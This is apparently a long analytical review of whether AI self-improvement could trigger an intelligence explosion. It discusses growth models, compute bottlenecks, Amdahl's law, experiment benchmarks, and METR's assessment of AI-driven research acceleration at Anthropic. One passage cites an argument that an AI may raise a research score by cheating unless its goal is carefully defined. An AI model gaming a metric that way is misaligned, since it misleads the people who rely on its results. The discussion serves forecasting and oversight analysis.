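Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* brings several of these objections together. The hypothesis it attacks says that AI will improve its own general intelligence, that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and that it will cause a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the sustained acceleration:

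1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find, as the study by Bloom and his co-authors shows.
3. A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows.
4. Hardware faces physical limits.
5. In many fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophical defenders of the hypothesis have not met this burden. Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which the example of Turing supports at most over a small range of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard a system is to improve. Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives too little reason to think recalcitrance would stay low as AI improved.

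This is a persuasive criticism of those two arguments. Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom measured how quickly research gets harder, and defining speed as effort divided by resistance can't show that effort will grow faster than resistance. The five reasons are less decisive. The growth models already include the second through β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and they still allow acceleration when *r* is above 1. Ord's problem of scale applies to the fifth.

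Thorstad's example of world population also supports his case less than it seems to. Ord recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that for most of the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Growth therefore kept accelerating as the population rose from about a hundred thousand people to three billion, more than four orders of magnitude. The acceleration stopped when richer societies began to have fewer children, which broke the link between more resources and more people. AI companies have so far used extra resources to run more AI, although regulation or falling profits could change that.

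The demand for strong evidence remains reasonable. Estimates of *r* are a start, but they have wide ranges around the threshold, and Thorstad requires acceleration to last through several orders of magnitude. The estimates do narrow the disagreement. *The AI explosion might never happen* argues that each improvement would be harder to find than the last, but its author judged that view "mostly compatible" with Davidson's model of AI takeoff, differing only in being more conservative about how much self-improvement would add.

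### From human researchers to machines

Allen, Thorstad and Naam all assume that the returns people have had from research will continue when the researchers are machines. The optimistic estimates of *r* depend on the same assumption, because they come from the same history. Machines could get higher or lower returns than people have.

New ideas may be hard to find partly because each human researcher needs long training, which a copy of an AI does not need. If training time explains much of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors measured, β should be lower for machines.

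Machines could also become better researchers, but the standard model includes only the number of copies. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and makes each one 20% more productive. Research effort then rises 2.4-fold with each doubling, and the loop accelerates if *r* is above about 0.8.

Duplication could be worse among machines, however, because copies of one model lack the variety of a human community. Lambert expects this repetition, which would lower λ. If β is 0.3 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.25, *r* drops from 2 to about 0.8, and the loop fades instead of accelerating. Developers might avoid this by giving the copies different instructions or by training different models.

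Human researchers also had more and more computers to test their ideas on, and this growth may have produced much of the progress credited to the researchers. A sudden surge of AI researchers would have to share the existing chips. The historical data are of little help in estimating how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to records from four leading AI companies and got conflicting answers.

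## Would experiments and other slow steps hold automated research back?

Computer engineers faced a similar question in the 1960s when deciding whether to build machines with many processors. Gene Amdahl pointed out in a 1967 conference paper that some steps of a program must run one after another, and that extra processors don't shorten them. Under the resulting rule, now called Amdahl's law, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share of the work that cannot go faster (*Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer's blog post).

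Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research can't go more than five times faster unless AI also shortens the waiting.

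The law is simple arithmetic, but it treats the 20 days as fixed, and a better researcher might need fewer or smaller experiments. If AI halved the waiting, the limit would rise from five to ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this idea to tasks that only humans can do, using a model in which the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. The model leaves out the computation that experiments need. The argument from slow steps must therefore also assume that a better researcher cannot find a way round them.

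Even if software progress could speed up at most fivefold, one year could bring five years of progress. At the sixfold annual pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, that would be a gain of nearly 8,000 times, if ideas did not get harder to find.

### How far can thinking replace computation?

Economists use a more flexible version of the same argument. Research needs both thinking and computation, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computation per researcher.

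Let *C* be computation and *T* be thinking, both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weights, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½*C*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*T*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *C* × *T*. When σ is below 1 and computation stays fixed, the thinking term shrinks towards zero as thinking grows, and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

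| σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with a million times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5. Its ceiling in the example is five rather than two because waiting has a weight of 20% instead of 50%. The weights also matter at other values of σ. If σ is 0.8, raising the weight of computation from half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 16 to 5.

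These ceilings limit the speed of progress, not how far it can go. But once research reaches its top speed, more thinking can't make it faster, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that the returns to research (*r*) exceed 1. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

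If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but *r* multiplied by thinking's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put computation's share at about two thirds. That leaves one third for thinking, so *r* would have to be above 3. All their estimates are below that, and so is the highest of the language-model estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, 2.1.

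Much therefore depends on a number that economists have mostly measured in other industries. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that at this value an explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports other estimates, ranging from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, the corresponding ceilings range from about 2 to 100.

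### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, salaries and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they could see how far the companies shifted towards it.

In the first model, research needs thinking and raw computation. As computation got cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, thinking can readily replace computation, so limited computation would not put a ceiling on research progress.

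The second model assumes that research needs experiments nearly as large as the company's leading models. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computation got cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking brings no progress without extra experiments.

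The data are too weak to choose between the models, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, getting it wrong would not matter, but if it changed, the estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the second model, which measures the number of large experiments by dividing research computation by training computation. The assumption fixes that number in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs used only 10%.

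The first result is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated the price of computation differently, σ fell to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, although 1 is within the margin of error. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at more than 300, too high to matter much in the early stages of an explosion. Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now calls the findings inconclusive.

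### Davidson's ways round the bottleneck

Davidson gives three reasons to distrust estimates from other industries. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers more intelligent or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of σ, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson thinks fast AIs might do that in days or weeks.

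A more fundamental objection is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of computation. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula double, so research output doubles whatever the value of σ. The loop then depends only on *r*, as in the standard model.

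A sceptic can reply that experiments must grow with the leading AI models to stay useful, as Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes. Davidson answers that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computation over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is strong evidence against the claim that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence against the claim that thinking can replace them only partly, because the number of researchers also grew rapidly and may have made up for the missing experiments.

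Other evidence suggests that the need for large experiments could hold automated research back. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small experiments badly understate the transformer's advantage at scale. An AI might learn to predict such effects, but it would need some large runs to check its predictions.

Anthropic's small training runs have made the shortage less severe. The company used 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them did research at 20% of their capacity, they could supply enough compute for about 37 experiments a year of 10²⁶ FLOP each, or 3,700 at 1% of that size. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If training runs stay at about this size while the company's stock of chips grows, it will be able to run more near-frontier experiments.

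Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better, stop failures early and improve every part of the software. Davidson thinks it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold. In a survey of only eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Davidson admits that a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling.

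Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. The ceiling would then be at least 32 and would make little difference until thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. Even so, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a gain of five orders of magnitude in under a year. Forethought published that estimate in April 2025, before any direct test of how well AI designs experiments.

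### A test of experimental skill

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI system did all the programming. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

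The experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach equivalent scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the economists' formula, using Opus 5.5 has the same effect as giving the experts 2.3 times as much computation, so it raises the ceiling by the same factor. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

For experiments of this size, a better researcher finds ways around the slow step. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is improving faster at matching the experts with less computation than at surpassing them. The tasks are also far smaller than research on leading models, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

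Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to replace computation with thinking. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. This raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain, so the result doesn't settle how well thinking can replace experiments.

None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most either tuned an existing method or combined several. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this is a limitation of the test as much as of the models.

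Jaffe and Sherburn added the trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues to see what it could mean for self-improvement. If AI did all the research, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This assumes that skill in frontier research improves as fast as skill on small tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation.

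Faster chips may not help weaker AI researchers much. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight AI-run research projects on much faster chips and found no consistent improvement. The average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experimental design held the agents back, not a lack of computation. Computation could become the main limit once AI designs experiments well enough to make full use of the chips.

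### Steps that have to happen in order

More chips would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

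AI research has the same kind of delay. Many of the calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but may not shorten each run. If every new model takes three months to train, a company can train at most four successive generations in a year. Improvements that need less computing could still add up between those runs, but each would need its own tests.

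Trammell also points out that a million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. The tools that let them do so, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents, are what Trammell calls parallelization technology. The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast these tools improve:

1. If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard model's prediction holds.
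2. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
3. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring faster progress without continued acceleration.

Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can easily share code and records. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

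### Can AI research be turned into a score?

The TasteVal experiments gave every researcher a clear score to improve. Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that much of AI research has no measure of success that simple. He thinks recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep producing better models, that each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop never loses efficiency. He expects at least a year of rapid progress, but also enough friction to undermine all three assumptions.

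One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can work on lowering a model's loss on a test set, but users don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers take on the broader task of making many improvements work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

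Cindy Wu (not the economist who worked with Whitfill) made a related objection on X in November 2026, in response to Patel's essay on automating AI research. She argued that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it can't raise by cheating. In her view, turning vague concepts into such goals is most of the work of building general AI, and it requires data and training environments that are costly to get right.

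Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. They include a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on text from before 1700. He also argued that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods later helped in many other fields.

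The history of the transformer is good evidence that a narrow score can lead researchers to a general improvement. But none of Patel's measures is enough alone. Loss, for example, would not have shown the progress from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Using many measures at once would help, but researchers would again face the problem Lambert describes, of improving one ability without damaging others.

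Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this dispute by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly, while Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data it expected to resemble the hidden test. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models because the experts could still see their scores. The results suggest that an unclear goal slows AI research considerably but doesn't stop it.

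### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adapt.

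The conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates the delay with electric factories. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out how to rearrange their buildings and workforces around electricity. Software development may follow a similar course, since writing and debugging code was perhaps only a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI made that third instantaneous but didn't take over deciding what to build, testing it and maintaining it, a project would speed up by only 50%.

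Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but thinks the term covers very different achievements. When an AI tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, he calls it "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated search for better settings. He thinks replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world would be much harder. He expects self-improvement in the near term to help most with things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, whereas nobody has a clear test for creativity. He adds that even superintelligence would not remove some delays, such as the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of new medical treatments often take.

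These are good reasons to expect a gap between what AI can do and how much it changes the economy. They are weaker arguments against self-improvement itself, because an AI company can use its own system on its own chips without waiting for customers to reorganise or patients to complete a trial. Narayanan also says that the framework applies unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, so it cannot be evidence against such a break. His point about creativity does apply to self-improvement, although Patel thinks AI research needs less creativity than mathematics does.

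### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software could improve very far without more of the other things AI research needs. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier episode of Patel's podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, but they still expected explosive economic growth, with the economy doubling every year or two. These views are consistent if AI progress depends on many inputs that have to grow together.

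By November 2026, Erdil put the probability of an explosion that produces AIs more capable than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put it above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a range of 10–20% for the next three years.

Erdil traced the disagreement to whether software can improve by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. He thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely, though he did not claim it was impossible. Kokotajlo thought that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expected AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly as research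 sped up.

Kokotajlo is therefore assuming that better researchers will get around the slow steps, and Erdil wants more evidence before relying on that assumption. TasteVal supports Kokotajlo's view for small experiments, but nobody outside the companies has run a comparable test with experiments near the size of leading models. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects rapid progress long before then. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

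## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what will happen once AI can do all the research, but AI companies already use their own models for much of the work, so researchers can try to measure how much the models help today. A clear speed-up would refute the claim that no self-improvement loop exists, but it would be much weaker evidence against the claim that the loop fades. In the toy model, a loop with *k* = 0.9 gains 10, 9 and 8.1 points in its first three rounds, and one with *k* = 1.1 gains 10, 11 and 12.1. The totals are about 27 and 33, so only a precise measurement could distinguish them that early.

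### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company between mid-August and late October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself.

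METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could start using it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
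| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The figure of 1.7 comes from an Anthropic document that Mowshowitz compares with METR's result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the fourth row comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The test scores alone are therefore consistent with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

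METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. It also warned that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

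Anthropic's own estimate was close to this. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR used it to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

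### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, and 80% of the increase was due to AI, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

So far, AI has mainly helped people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

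Several other causes could explain the rise in scores. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or the new hires were unusually good. The same reasoning applies to training compute, and METR was confident that it had not caused the acceleration.

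A new training method could also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. AI could not yet help much with research then, so a doubling in the pace of progress is not by itself a sign of self-improvement. But this earlier jump can't easily explain the new one, because METR's baseline period starts in March 2024 and most of it falls after the jump.

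Companies also need chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI credit for some of what those chips contributed. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

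If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion would attribute 44% to AI's labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share falls below half. AI would still indirectly cause the rest, because the extra chips would have been less useful without it. But the correction matters for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, where a company could not buy more chips to match its faster researchers.

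### Who controlled the evidence?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR disclosed that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

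One critic, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio, describes METR as having close ties to the industry and the assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic" (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). He also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Evidence of rapid progress could help sell those shares.

Anthropic invited METR, but "commissioned" is misleading if it suggests payment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed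 the person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

METR is unlikely to have simply repeated what Anthropic wanted to hear, because it has criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, badly framed staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Salvaggio's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. METR itself said that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports a figure of 2 rather than 1.4.

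Salvaggio also objects to the tests. Most have answers that a computer can check, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks of that kind. Scores could therefore rise quickly without similar progress in the other abilities that research needs. The objection doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which covers only well-specified tasks, but it limits how much can be inferred from the doubling about self-improvement.

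### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a useful check on these results because it doesn't depend on a set of test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that developers use them to compare their models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the loss.

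overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model.

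Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

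But this doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first line drops over the whole period to February 2026, which suggests that loss barely changed for much of the time after GPT-4. Capability kept rising during those years, and Epoch AI found that the rise sped up. Much of that progress came from reasoning, which doesn't lower the loss. The factor of seven is so large partly because it compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI was improving its models in other ways.

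The cause of the recent fall in loss is also unclear. OpenAI may have used much larger training runs, although under the usual scaling laws each further reduction in loss requires a greater multiple of computation than the last. Better data could also have helped. OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more or better code might lower it without improving predictions of other text as much. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That agrees with Kaplan's view of progress at Anthropic, but people can find more efficient methods too. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but it doesn't reliably show how much AI contributed.

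### Why do AI agents still fail at research on their own?

Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 with much less flattering results. It tested whether AI agents could conduct AI research by themselves, using questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the papers. The human researchers then graded their work.

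The agents managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They did not use feedback effectively, and they kept pursuing approaches that were plainly failing instead of starting over.

These results are compatible with METR's because the study tested whether agents could do research without people, whereas METR estimated how fast a company improves when its employees use models. If a task takes someone ten hours, and an AI produces a flawed draft that the person can correct in four, the AI fails the test every time, but the person still finishes two and a half times as fast. Anthropic's staff also have stronger internal models and can choose which parts of a project to hand over.

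Even so, the study suggests that research still needs people to choose ideas and judge results. Until AI can do that, Amdahl's law implies that human judgement, as well as experiments, will limit how much research speeds up.

### From slower developers to faster ones

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 trial by METR, followed 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

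The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But its finding about misjudgement still matters, because many later figures come from people's own estimates. METR (2026) noted in July that Anthropic staff had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and that another survey had found a gain of about twofold. Both figures came with strong caveats. By October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times faster.

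METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) later tried a method that doesn't depend on such estimates. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 adds over working without AI, so the total benefit could be larger. But this was a pilot on a single task, and AI tends to do best on tasks that, like this one, have a clear score.

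### Why AI-written code is a poor measure

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. That figure is consistent with very different effects on speed. Total output would be five times what it was if people wrote as much code as before and Claude's was all extra, but unchanged if Claude only replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

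The amount of code produced is more informative than the share written by AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity could rise much less than the amount of code. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output.

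The extra code may also be worth less, because people used to program only their most promising ideas, and the experiments they skipped were probably less valuable on average. Quality is another problem. In March, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

Research also involves much more than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind them at choosing goals. A company could therefore have AI write all of its code while the pace of its research still depended on people.

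Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of "4x more productive." Under this definition, the company would be equally happy to keep the AI or to trade it for employees who did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to have reached that level.

### Can the faster pace last?

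If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, since the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.
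2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments doesn't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to be larger still by now, perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold boost is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR considers those polls very loose evidence. Tadepalli's point about research computation also weakens the second step. If experiments had grown as much as labour, each would have needed to grow only two- to threefold.

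Cotra's third step bears on whether the loop fades. Suppose AI's help doubled the pace of software progress and then stopped growing. In the standard model, if software had been improving sixfold a year and β is 0.6, the pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 1.4 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. A doubling that lasted a whole year would therefore suggest that AI's help had kept growing.

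METR found some evidence of a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress, because Anthropic's newest unreleased models made that look more plausible than a single jump. This is a reason to doubt that Naam's estimate that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak still holds. But the measurements are too imprecise to show whether the pace is still rising, holding steady or starting to fall. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but sceptics dispute that it will compound.

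*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including details of possible bottlenecks and its forecasts for its future models.

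## Do the infeasibility arguments assume their conclusion?

Current measurements can't show whether the self-improvement loop will fade, so both sides rely on premises about what a better researcher would find. Each side has accused the other of begging the question, which means arguing from a premise that people would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion.

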